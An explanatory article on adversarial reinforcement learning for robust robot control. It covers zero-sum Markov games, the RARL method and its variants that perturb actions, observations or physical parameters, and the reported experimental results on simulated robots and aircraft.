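# Training reinforcement-learning agents against adversaries: robustness, convergence and the problem of dimension

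## What game do the two agents play?

Adversarial reinforcement learning is a method for training a control program, usually in simulation, so that it keeps working under conditions its training never included. Two programs learn together. The protagonist learns a task, such as making a simulated robot walk, and the adversary learns to make the protagonist fail, for instance by pushing the robot's feet. After training, the engineers keep only the protagonist.

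Researchers train agents against an adversary because a policy tuned to one simulator can do badly once the friction, the masses or other physical constants change, and every simulator gets some of them wrong. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treat such errors as forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts on a robot much like a push against its direction of motion. If enough modelling errors act this way, a program that searches for harmful pushes can substitute for them in training, and nobody has to list them.

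### Learning with one agent

Reinforcement learning breaks a task into steps. At each step the agent observes a state (for a walking robot, its joint angles and velocities) and picks an action (the torque at each joint). It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A task of this form is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for every state, either a single action or a probability for each possible action. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode,

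```
r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …
```

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy for some episodes, uses them to estimate which small change in the parameters would raise the expected return fastest, and makes that change. Actions that led to better returns than usual become more probable. The estimate is noisy because two episodes under the same policy can end very differently, so many methods add a critic, a second network that estimates the return expected after an action in a state. Training pushes the critic's estimate at each step toward the reward just received plus γ times its estimate one step later. The policy network, called the actor when there is a critic, then learns from the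 critic's estimates.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is one such method, and later experiments on adversarial training rely on it. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by a coefficient called the temperature. The agent learns from stored past experience as well as fresh episodes. SAC trains two critics. Because the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimates, it tends to find actions that a critic has overrated. SAC therefore uses the smaller of the two estimates, both in the critics' training targets and in improving the actor (*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, 2020). It also has two further networks, which are slowly updated copies of the critics that steady the targets (*SACn*, 2025).

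### Adding an opponent

Two opposed learners play a two-player zero-sum Markov game, a model that *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought into the field. Like an MDP, the game has states and rewards, but it has two sets of actions, one for each player. Both players see the state and act at the same moment, and the next state depends on both actions. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. An MDP is the special case in which the adversary has only one action.

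In one of Pinto and colleagues' tasks, the protagonist controls the three joints of a one-legged hopping robot with an eleven-dimensional state, while the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. The adversary budget is the cap on that force. The game becomes ordinary reinforcement learning when the budget is zero. If the budget is large enough, the adversary can always prevent the robot from hopping, which leaves the protagonist nothing to learn.

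Write μ for the protagonist's policy, ν for the adversary's, and J(μ, ν) for the expected return when they meet. The protagonist's objective is

```
max over μ, min over ν, of J(μ, ν)
```

which reads from the inside out. Take some policy μ and let the adversary find the ν that drives the return lowest. That ν is the adversary's best response to μ, and the return it leaves is the score of μ. The protagonist wants the policy with the highest score. Littman notes what this criterion favours: a conservative policy that can force any opponent to a draw beats a daring one that wins heavily against some opponents and loses heavily to others.

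A Nash equilibrium is a pair (μ\*, ν\*) in which each policy is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone:

```
J(μ, ν*) ≤ J(μ*, ν*) ≤ J(μ*, ν)    for every μ and every ν
```

The pair is at a saddle point of J, a maximum with respect to the protagonist's policy and a minimum with respect to the adversary's. When the policies are neural networks, "saddle point" usually refers to a maximum in the protagonist's parameters and a minimum in the adversary's. Such a point may be only local. If neither network can gain from a small change to its parameters but one could gain from a larger change, the pair is not an equilibrium of the game.

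### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose the game has one state and lasts one step. The protagonist picks a long or a short stride, the adversary pushes from behind or from the front, and the table gives the protagonist's payoff.

| | Push from behind | Push from the front |
|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 3 | 0 |
| Short stride | 1 | 2 |

If the protagonist must commit to one stride, the highest payoff it can guarantee is 1, because the short stride yields at least 1 and the long one can yield 0. If the adversary must commit to one push, the lowest payoff it can hold the protagonist to is 2, because a push from the front concedes at most 2 and a push from behind can concede 3. These two values differ, so no cell of the table is an equilibrium. When the protagonist takes a long stride, the adversary pushes from the front. The protagonist then shortens its stride, the adversary switches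 to pushing from behind, and the protagonist returns to the long stride.

The gap closes if both agents randomise. If the protagonist takes the long stride with probability p, it expects 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p against a push from behind and 0p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against a push from the front. The first rises with p and the second falls, so its worst case is best where the two are equal, at p = 1/4, where it expects 1.5. If the adversary pushes from behind with probability q, a long stride earns 3q on average and a short one 2 − q. These are equal at q = 1/2, where both are 1.5. The protagonist can therefore guarantee an expected 1.5 by mixing (1/4, 3/4), and the adversary can hold it to that by mixing (1/2, 1/2), so the value of the game is 1.5.

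If the protagonist had always taken the short stride, an adversary that knew this would have reduced that value by half a point, and if it had always taken the long stride, to zero. This need for randomness is the main difference from single-agent learning, where there is always a best policy that involves no randomness.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite one-step game of this kind has such a solution, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to games of many steps with finite episodes. At the solution, max-min and min-max are equal. Pinto and colleagues state the same equality for their game, as does *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023). But the equality applies to the full set of randomised policies, and a network that outputs a single bell-shaped distribution over torques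 can represent only some of them. With a restricted set, a gap like the one between 1 and 2 can reappear.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Exploitability is how much an opponent gains by switching to a best response against a fixed policy. Suppose the protagonist in the table always takes the short stride while the adversary mixes half and half, giving a payoff of 1.5. If the adversary switches to pushing from behind every time, the payoff falls to 1, so the protagonist's policy has an exploitability of 0.5. Against the (1/4, 3/4) mixture, an opponent gains nothing by switching. For a pair of policies, *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds up what each player could gain by switching, and this sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* takes the average instead, so published figures for the same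 pair can differ by a factor of two.

In a large game, nobody can compute the best response exactly. But freezing one player leaves the other with an ordinary single-agent problem, so *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses standard reinforcement learning to search for the best response. Errors in this search can only make the frozen policy look safer than it is, because the opponent it finds may be weaker than the best response but cannot be stronger.

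Littman had already run a test of this sort in 1994, using a soccer game on a four-by-five grid. The attacker has to randomise, because a clever defender can block any fixed move indefinitely. Littman trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning, which learns a table of action values and picks the action with the highest value. He trained two more with his own variant, minimax-Q, which keeps a value for every pair of the two players' actions and solves a small matrix game in each state. For each algorithm, one learner practised against random play and the other against a copy of itself. He then froze all four policies and trained a challenger against each.

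| Policy | Games won against a hand-built opponent | Games won against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, trained against itself | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The policy with the best record against the hand-built opponent could not score at all against an opponent trained to beat it. Littman attributed its earlier success to luck, because it had happened on a defence that suited the hand-built opponent perfectly. The minimax-Q policies did far better but did not break even, as a true equilibrium policy would have done. Littman concluded that a million steps of training had not been enough.

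Some researchers later objected to freezing the agent for testing, because an agent that keeps learning can correct itself once an opponent starts to exploit it. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman grants that the split between training and testing is artificial but holds that it is reasonable to want a finished policy that is good without further learning. He also argued in the original paper that an opponent could lead an adapting agent to learn a bad policy and then exploit it. The frozen test is plainly the relevant one for a robot controller whose parameters are fixed when it leaves the simulator.

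### Where the game came from

Lloyd Shapley defined the model in 1953 under the name of stochastic games and proved that it has an equilibrium in policies that do not change over time (Solan and Vieille, 2015, *Stochastic games*). Littman writes in his retrospective that he learned this only after publishing. He had thought of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs, but MDPs came later, in 1957.

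Starting around 1980, control engineers developed a different approach to the worst case, called H-infinity control. It starts from a model of a machine that is known to be slightly wrong and treats the error as a disturbance fed into the system. The designer looks for a controller that limits how strongly disturbances are amplified into errors. If the amplification is at most some bound b, the system remains stable under every stable modelling error whose own amplification is below 1/b. Finding such a controller amounts to solving a game in which one player picks the control and the other picks the disturbance, with a penalty on the second player for the size of the disturbance.

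Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, first presented in 2000 and published in a journal in 2005, turned this into a learning method. An actor learns the control, a "disturber" learns the worst disturbance, and both use the same critic. The adversary is limited by a penalty on disturbance, where Pinto and colleagues use a cap on force, and if the penalty is too low the game has no solution. On a linearised pendulum, the learned controller came close to the one that H-infinity theory gives analytically. On the full task of swinging a pendulum upright, Morimoto and Doya trained with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested at 3 kg and 0.3. The robust controller still managed the swing and a standard one did not. At the original settings the standard controller needed fewer swings, so robustness had reduced nominal performance, meaning performance in the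 unmodified environment. This is thin evidence because it comes from one pendulum at one altered setting, but most later experiments have a similar design.

Operations researchers worried about transition probabilities estimated from limited data. Iyengar (2002; journal version 2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaces each estimated distribution over next states with a set of plausible ones and scores a policy by its worst case over the sets. He interprets this as a game against an adversary who observes the policy and then picks the distributions. The theory assumes what he calls rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice in one state at one step does not restrict its later choices. This assumption makes it possible to solve the problem backwards, step by step, but it can be too pessimistic. For example, if the friction of a floor was estimated wrongly, the error stays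 the same all day, whereas a rectangular adversary may make the floor slippery at one step and high-friction at the next. Iyengar acknowledges that the assumption does not always fit.

In Iyengar's version of the game, unlike the example of strides and pushes above, the decision maker has no need to randomise. His adversary can choose a separate distribution for each action, so in effect it responds to the action taken. If the adversary in the table could see the stride before pushing, the long stride would always earn 0 and the short one 1, so mixing them would earn less on average than always taking the short one. In adversarial reinforcement learning the two players usually move at the same time, so randomising can help.

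Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that for well-chosen sets of distributions the worst-case calculation takes almost no more computation than the ordinary one. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case travel time even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.

These exact methods work through every state, and their guarantees are for states and actions that can be listed. A robot's joint angles and the forces on its feet vary continuously, so they can't be. Pinto and colleagues point out that even when the actions can be listed, the computation needed to solve a Markov game through its matrix games grows exponentially with the number of actions. Morimoto and Atkeson (2002) took an early step towards larger problems with a worst-case form of trajectory optimisation.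 Their simulated five-link biped kept walking under disturbances that made it fall when it used the standard form. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained both players as neural networks instead of solving the game exactly.

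## How is an agent trained against an adversary?

Pinto and colleagues' 2017 method, Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), trains the two networks in turns, freezing one while the other learns. Freezing one player leaves the other with an ordinary MDP, so any single-agent method can train it.

### The training loop

Both networks start with random parameters. To collect data, the program runs a batch of episodes, called rollouts. At each step, both agents receive the same state. The protagonist outputs its controls, usually joint torques, and the adversary outputs forces. The simulator applies both, then computes the next state and the reward r. After the batch, the protagonist learns from the states, its own actions and r, and the adversary learns from the states, its own forces and −r.

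```
set the parameters of both networks at random
repeat N_iter times:
    repeat N_μ times:                  # adversary frozen
        run a batch of episodes with both agents acting
        update the protagonist to raise the sum of r
    repeat N_ν times:                  # protagonist frozen
        run a batch of episodes with both agents acting
        update the adversary to raise the sum of −r
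return both policies
```

Every update uses a new batch, because the policy-gradient estimate assumes that the current policies generated the data. Pinto and colleagues made the updates with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update may change the policy.

The max-min objective scores each protagonist against the adversary's best response, but this loop gives the adversary only N_ν updates from where it last stopped. The protagonist therefore always trains against a somewhat outdated opponent. Training the adversary to completion in every round would be slow. Freezing it permanently would be worse, since the protagonist could overfit to one fixed pattern of pushes. In principle the rounds continue until neither policy changes much, but the experiments stopped after a fixed 100 rounds for the easiest task and 500 for the others. Pinto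 and colleagues don't report N_μ or N_ν, and some later implementations set both to 1.

### Forces on five simulated robots

The 2017 experiments used five standard tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test problems. The tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and all five robots move in a plane.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Protagonist controls | Adversary controls |
|---|---|---|---|
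| InvertedPendulum | 4 | a force on the cart | a 2D force on the centre of the pole |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 joints | a 3D force on the centre of the body |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 joints | a 2D force on the foot |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 joints | 2D forces on the torso and both feet (6 numbers) |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 joints | 2D forces on both feet (4 numbers) |

An engineer has to choose where the adversary's forces act. Pinto and colleagues see this as an advantage, because someone who knows the robot can direct those forces at its weak points. They thought giving the adversary the protagonist's own controls was the naive option, like having a learner and an instructor fight over a dual-control car.

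Once the contact points are fixed, the cap on the force determines the difficulty. As the cap rises, more training episodes go badly, so the protagonist gets more practice at recovering and less at moving normally. Pinto and colleagues report that very large forces skew the data so much that learning becomes unstable. They don't give the caps they used, which makes the experiments hard to repeat exactly, and their method doesn't include a way to choose the cap for a new robot. Some later methods raise the cap gradually during training.

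The adversaries learned sensible tactics. On the pendulum task, when the cart was still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel. The protagonist then had to speed up to stay under the pole and risked running off the end of the track, whereas it could have countered a push the other way by slowing down. On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air. When the foot touched the ground, it pushed upwards, which took weight off the foot and reduced its grip.

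### What the 2017 experiments found

For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with TRPO and no adversary, each from a different random seed. They took the best policy from each group and measured its return without an adversary.

| Task | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
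| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's return was 7% higher on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but very slightly lower on Hopper and Swimmer. These results compare the best of 50 runs for each method, so they don't show what someone who trains a controller once would typically get. The ± figures show how much one policy's return varied, not how much results differed between seeds.

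The curves for all 50 seeds are more informative and show that RARL had the higher average return on all four harder tasks. When Pinto and colleagues ranked the policies from worst to best, RARL was clearly ahead on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper, and the runs on Hopper also varied much less. The adversary seems to have prevented bad runs on Hopper and Swimmer without improving the best one.

These results are for nominal performance, which was not the main aim. To measure robustness, Pinto and colleagues froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, a retrained-adversary test much like the one Littman used for his soccer policies. The RARL policies did better than the TRPO policies. This is not very surprising, because the new adversary pushed at the same points as the one used in RARL training.

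The tests with altered physics are more interesting, because no adversary had changed mass or friction during training. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum, or of the torso on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and left out Swimmer because its policy hardly depends on mass. The RARL policies kept more of their return than the TRPO policies across the range of masses. They also kept more when friction changed on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, where the TRPO policies lost a lot of return once friction moved away from its training value. When mass and friction changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the RARL policies earned more return for most combinations.

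So practice against pushes carried over to a different kind of change. However, the baseline had trained with no disturbances. Random pushes of the same size might have worked as well, but Pinto and colleagues did not test this.

### Altering the action

RARL needs a simulator that lets a program push on chosen parts of the robot. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, removed this requirement by letting the adversary act through the robot's own motors, much as in the dual-control car, but with a limited share of the control. They defined two versions. In both, a is the protagonist's action, a′ is the adversary's, and a number δ between 0 and 1 is the adversary budget. (Tessler and colleagues write α. The δ is the notation of Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial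 training with Langevin Dynamics*.)

```
takeover:   the robot executes a′ with probability δ, otherwise a
mixture:    the robot executes (1 − δ)·a + δ·a′
```

Takeover represents sudden events, such as someone shoving the robot, while the mixture represents a steady interfering force, such as the drag of extra weight. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and δ is 0.1. If the protagonist's command is 0.8 and the adversary's is −1, the motor receives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62. The adversary can shift a command by at most 0.2, and only when the protagonist commands full power in the opposite direction.

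The two versions behave differently as games. Suppose a vehicle has a post straight ahead. Its steering command u runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), its reward is |u|, and δ is one half. Under the mixture, a protagonist that always steers full left earns nothing, because the adversary steers full right and the two cancel. If the protagonist instead chooses between full left and full right by tossing a coin, it earns one half on average whatever the adversary does. Under takeover, the protagonist doesn't need to randomize, because full left earns 1 whenever it is in control, whatever the adversary does.

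Tessler and colleagues prove that the takeover game always has an optimal policy without randomness, while the mixture game sometimes does not. They also show that the takeover game is a special case of robust MDPs with a rectangular set of transition probabilities, which Iyengar and others had studied. Their algorithm for this game repeatedly solves the protagonist's problem exactly against the current adversary, then improves the adversary by one step. If the adversary takes its full step, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium value by at most the discount factor γ.

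That guarantee needs exact calculation. For robots, Tessler and colleagues used neural networks and DDPG, an actor-critic method whose policies are deterministic. One critic estimates the return of the two policies acting together. The protagonist updates its policy by gradient ascent on this estimate, and the adversary by gradient descent. Because neither policy can choose actions at random, the method may be unable to reach the best policy in the mixture game. Tessler and colleagues call the method a heuristic.

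Tessler and colleagues tuned the settings on Hopper, with five seeds per setting, and tested the policies at masses not used in training. Takeover worked best with δ between 0.1 and 0.15. The mixture showed no clear pattern, and slight changes to the settings could alter its results drastically. With δ at 0.1, both versions beat plain DDPG on most of the other tasks, even with no disturbance. The exception was InvertedPendulum, where takeover training did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that the settings tuned on Hopper did not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for a robot balancing a pole.

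In the best takeover setting, the protagonist had ten updates for each one of the adversary's. When Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more updates than the protagonist, the results got worse, although in theory the order of maximising and minimising should not matter for takeover. The total number of updates was the same, so the protagonist may have had too few. They also tried collecting all the data with the protagonist alone in control while still training it to be robust. The mixture version kept most of its benefit, but the takeover version lost its advantage, apparently because its protagonist needs to experience the interruptions.

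An action adversary can imitate only physical changes that a different motor command could also produce, such as the effects of worn gears or weak motors. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that it cannot reproduce RARL's separate forces. For example, no joint can match a push that lifts the hopper's foot. An action adversary also cannot imitate a change in what the robot sees, such as different lighting.

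### Distorting the observation

A car's GPS may be wrong by a metre, and a plan based on the wrong position can put the car into a wall. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate the state-adversarial MDP. In this game the true state is s, and the adversary shows the agent a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The agent chooses its action from ŝ, but the environment responds from s. In the experiments on simulated robots, B(s) is a box, so the adversary may shift every reading by up to ε, after the readings are scaled to comparable ranges. For Hopper ε was 0.075, and for Walker2d it was 0.05.

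With the protagonist frozen, the adversary still faces an ordinary MDP, because it sees the true state. But the protagonist faces a partially observable problem even when the adversary is frozen, because the same reading can come from several true states. It therefore helps the protagonist to remember earlier readings and actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), using a small grid with a target and some traps. A policy that is optimal with correct readings repeatedly walks into a trap when the adversary shifts the agent's apparent position by one cell. A policy with only eight memory states reaches the target almost every time.

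Adding distorted readings to ordinary training did not work. In the 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the critic to find harmful distortions and applied them in half or all of the training steps. On Hopper, the return without an attack fell from 3168 to 174 when half the training steps were attacked, and to 6 when all were. They had more success when they trained without an adversary and penalised the policy for changing its action when the reading moved within the box.

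The 2021 method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), resembles RARL. An adversary network outputs a shift for each reading, and the program clips the shifts to the box. The two players take turns, one update each, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. Zhang and colleagues also tried ATLA with a recurrent network, which gives the protagonist a memory, and with the penalty from 2020. They reported results more strictly than Pinto and colleagues had. For each setting they trained 21 agents, tested each against six kinds of attack, including newly trained adversaries, and reported the agent with the median robustness. The table gives that agent's return under the attack that lowered it most.

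| Task (readings) | PPO | Penalty only | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 636 | 1076 | 976 | 1224 | 1772 |
| Walker2d (17) | 1086 | 2908 | 2213 | 3219 | 3239 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | −660 | 3028 | 2170 | 2485 | 4806 |
| Ant (111) | −872 | 2511 | 33 | 716 | 3765 |

A negative return here means that the adversary tricked the robot into running backwards. Under attack, ATLA improved on PPO in all four tasks, and adding memory improved it further. ATLA without memory reduced nominal performance on all four, for example from 7117 to 5417 on HalfCheetah. The weakest result under attack is on Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 readings, where training against the learned adversary helped little until Zhang and colleagues added the penalty. ATLA did well on HalfCheetah, which had the same ε and far fewer readings, though its returns varied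 widely between episodes. This fits the idea that adversarial training works less well in high dimensions, but the two robots differ in much more than the number of readings.

ATLA policies may also learn to resist only one kind of adversary. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) repeated the alternating training with a different attack algorithm as the adversary. Each group of agents did better against the attack it had trained with, but when the attacks were swapped, the original ATLA agents' performance fell far more than the new agents' did. The experiments also suggest that training the adversary can be the slowest part of the process.

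An observation adversary represents noisy or biased sensors and deliberate tampering with them, but not a heavier torso or a slippery floor, because it never changes the true state or how the environment responds. Zhang and colleagues recommend robust MDPs for changes like these.

### Changing the physical parameters

If the simulator's constants may be wrong, the adversary can be allowed to change them. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues mentioned suddenly altering friction or mass as one of the "super-powers" a simulated adversary could have, but in all their experiments the adversary applied forces instead.

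*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) trains such an adversary for a small uncrewed aircraft that has to follow looping paths in wind. The simulator computes the air's effect on the aircraft from six coefficients, three for forces and three for turning moments, and the adversary adds an error to each. Limits based on flight data restrict how large each error may be and how fast it may change between steps. Only the adversary, not the protagonist, observes the current errors. Each round updates each player once with PPO.

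Marquis and colleagues made the comparison that was missing in 2017 by also training policies with random errors that obeyed the same limits. They trained four policies per setting and flew each one 1,000 times in simulation against an adversary that had trained on a separate, conventional controller.

| Training | Mean distance from the path | Average of the largest distance in each flight |
|---|---|---|
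| Random errors, 100 rounds | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Adversary, 100 rounds | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Random errors, 500 rounds | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary, 500 rounds | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 100 rounds, training against the adversary had made the policies worse, probably because the protagonist was still learning to fly while its opponent kept changing. After 500 rounds, all four adversarially trained policies had smaller mean errors than any of the four trained for equally long with random errors. Adversarial training reduced errors more at the worst moments of a flight than on average. Four policies per setting is a small sample, and Marquis and colleagues had not yet flown the real aircraft. They trained another policy for 1,000 adversarial rounds, and its mean error under adversarial errors was 2.77 m. They report no policy trained for 1,000 rounds with random errors, so it is unclear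 whether the advantage would last with longer training.

This adversary is closer to RARL's than it looks, because an error in a coefficient acts as an extra force or moment. The simulator calculates each force or moment by multiplying a coefficient by the aircraft's dimensions and the air pressure due to its speed, so the effect of an error grows with the square of the airspeed. The limit on how fast the errors may change makes them more realistic than pushes that can reverse at every step, since a badly measured constant does not change suddenly.

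A parameter adversary is the most direct way to represent a mismeasured mass, friction or drag. Its limits can be based on measurements, which is harder to do for limits on imaginary pushes. But it covers only the parameters its designers included. It doesn't represent faulty sensors, and if the simulator leaves out an effect, such as the bending of a wing, there may be no parameter to change.

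## Why should a learned adversary make a policy more robust?

In the 2017 tests by Pinto and colleagues, policies trained against pushes also performed better when masses and friction changed. There are three main explanations for results like this. First, an equilibrium policy has a guaranteed minimum return. Second, errors in a simulator affect a robot much as forces do, so training against forces prepares it for those errors. Third, an adversary that keeps learning continues to find situations that the protagonist handles badly.

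### The equilibrium guarantee

Suppose training has reached an equilibrium (μ\*, ν\*), and let v be the value of the game, J(μ\*, ν\*). Two lines show why μ\* is robust:

```
J(μ*, ν) ≥ J(μ*, ν*) = v                  for every allowed ν
min over ν of J(μ, ν) ≤ J(μ, ν*) ≤ v      for every μ
```

The top line holds because ν\* is a best response to μ\*, so no other allowed adversary can push the return lower. The bottom line holds because μ\* is a best response to ν\*, so no protagonist can guarantee more than v. The cap on force allows zero force, so nominal performance is also at least v.

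The guarantee covers only disturbances that the adversary was allowed to produce. In the game of strides and pushes, v was 1.5, and the protagonist could secure it by taking the long stride a quarter of the time. If the adversary could also push from the side, which was not in the original table, and that push gave either stride a payoff of −1, the same policy would earn −1 against it. For a robot, the disturbance has to act at the modelled places, stay within the budget, and depend only on what the adversary could observe. Even then, v is an average, and the payoff in a single episode can be lower.

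The protagonist's and adversary's policies must also form an exact equilibrium. If the protagonist's policy has an exploitability of ε, its guaranteed return is ε less than its return against the adversary it trained with, and nobody knows ε exactly for neural networks.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, give an example of a gap in the allowed set. They trained an adversary to push a simulated four-legged robot with up to 100 N along each of two axes, but let it push sideways in only one direction. The adversary learned to knock the robot over. They trained the walking policy further against these pushes, then trained a new adversary that could push sideways in both directions. The new adversary also knocked the robot over, mainly by pushing in the direction that the first could not use.

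If the designer penalises the size of the disturbance instead of capping it, the guarantee weakens gradually as the disturbance grows. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) studies a linear system in which the protagonist minimises a cost and the adversary incurs a penalty that grows with the square of its disturbance. Rearranging the equilibrium inequality shows that the protagonist's cost is at most the value of the game plus that penalty. This bound also holds for disturbances that depend nonlinearly on the state, although the equilibrium adversary is itself linear.

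### Simulator errors as forces

The guarantee is useful for an inaccurate simulator only if its errors resemble something the adversary can do. Extra mass does. If a body of mass m is really heavier by Δm, Newton's second law gives

```
(m + Δm)·a = F,   so   m·a = F − Δm·a
```

The heavier body therefore moves exactly like the simulated one with an extra force of −Δm·a. With 0.5 kg of extra mass and an acceleration of 2 m/s², this force is 1 N and opposes the acceleration. When the body brakes, the force reverses and pushes it forward. Gravity also adds a constant downward load of about 4.9 N.

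To imitate the heavier body, an adversary must apply enough force where the mass is. It must also anticipate the acceleration, which depends partly on what the protagonist does at the same moment. In the 2017 experiments on Hopper and Walker2d, the adversary pushed only the feet, while the tests changed the mass of the torso. The improvement on those robots probably came partly from something less exact than this imitation, such as general practice at recovering balance.

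Training against disturbing forces does not always help a policy handle changed masses. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart, with twenty seeds per method, then changed the masses of the pole and cart. At each method's worst combination of masses, the average cost was 21.85 for RARL and 19.40 for policies trained without disturbances (lower is better). Results varied so much between seeds that this difference means little, but there is no sign that RARL helped.

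An adversary that sees only the current state and pushes on a foot cannot reproduce the effects of some errors. When there is a delay, a motor carries out a command that the policy chose for an earlier state. The equivalent force is the difference between the old command and the new one, and it acts at the motor. A faulty sensor causes a similar problem, since a false reading makes the robot apply the wrong torque. If the simulator leaves out a part that bends, the missing force depends on how that part moved earlier, which the simulated state does not record.

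The opposite mismatch occurs when the adversary produces disturbances that no real error would. Shi and colleagues found that adversaries trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tended to flip between the largest disturbances in opposite directions, while the robot's real errors in estimating its tilt did not. The researchers made the disturbances smoother by penalising large weights in the adversary's network. Without such limits, a protagonist may perform worse because it has learned to resist disturbances that never occur.

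### A moving supply of hard cases

Even without an equilibrium, an adversary can improve the training data. Pinto and colleagues compare RARL to hard-example mining, in which engineers train an image classifier mainly on the examples it currently gets wrong. An adversary improves the data in this way only if it keeps learning. In the stride game, a protagonist that only meets a push from the front learns the short stride and earns 2, but drops to 1 when a push comes from behind. An adversary that was still learning would have switched to pushing from behind.

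The adversary in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found weak points in this way. It could distort a humanoid robot's sensor readings and motor commands, but received a fixed penalty for each step on which it did so. In one simulated walk, it did nothing on flat ground, then interfered briefly as the robot reached stairs, making the robot fall. Across the tests, it attacked more often on harder terrain.

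The penalty also affected the protagonist's performance. When the adversary attacked at every step and the disturbances were large, the protagonist performed worse in undisturbed simulation than one trained with random disturbances. The researchers attributed this to excessive caution. When the penalty was too high, the adversary attacked so rarely that the protagonist learned little from the attacks.

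An adversary finds only the weaknesses it is rewarded for exploiting. Shi and colleagues first rewarded theirs with the negative of the protagonist's reward, as in RARL. It learned to make the robot track its target speed badly and strain its joints, but never to make it fall. The reward was zero after a fall, so bad walking could lower the return more than falling. They then rewarded the adversary directly for falls, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues likewise based their adversary's reward on instability. This may suit a robot whose owner cares mostly about falls, but an adversary that maximises falls is no longer minimising J, so the top line of the derivation and the equilibrium guarantee no longer apply.

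### The link to conditional value at risk

Pinto and colleagues also give a statistical argument for training on bad cases. Suppose an engineer has a probability distribution over possible simulators, and a policy earns an expected return ρ in each. Maximising the average of ρ can produce a policy that works in most simulators and fails badly in a few. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over only the worst fraction α:

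```
CVaR_α = E[ρ | ρ ≤ Q_α(ρ)]
```

Here Q_α(ρ) is the return that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. If a policy earns 1 in one of ten equally likely simulators, 3 in another and more than 3 in the other eight, its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2, the average of the two lowest returns. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. EPOpt, a 2016 method, samples physical parameters such as mass and friction and trains on the worst-performing share. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes this as a soft version of the minimax objective.

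RARL uses an adversary to find the bad episodes, and a cap on the adversary's force replaces α. Pinto and colleagues argue that a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile.

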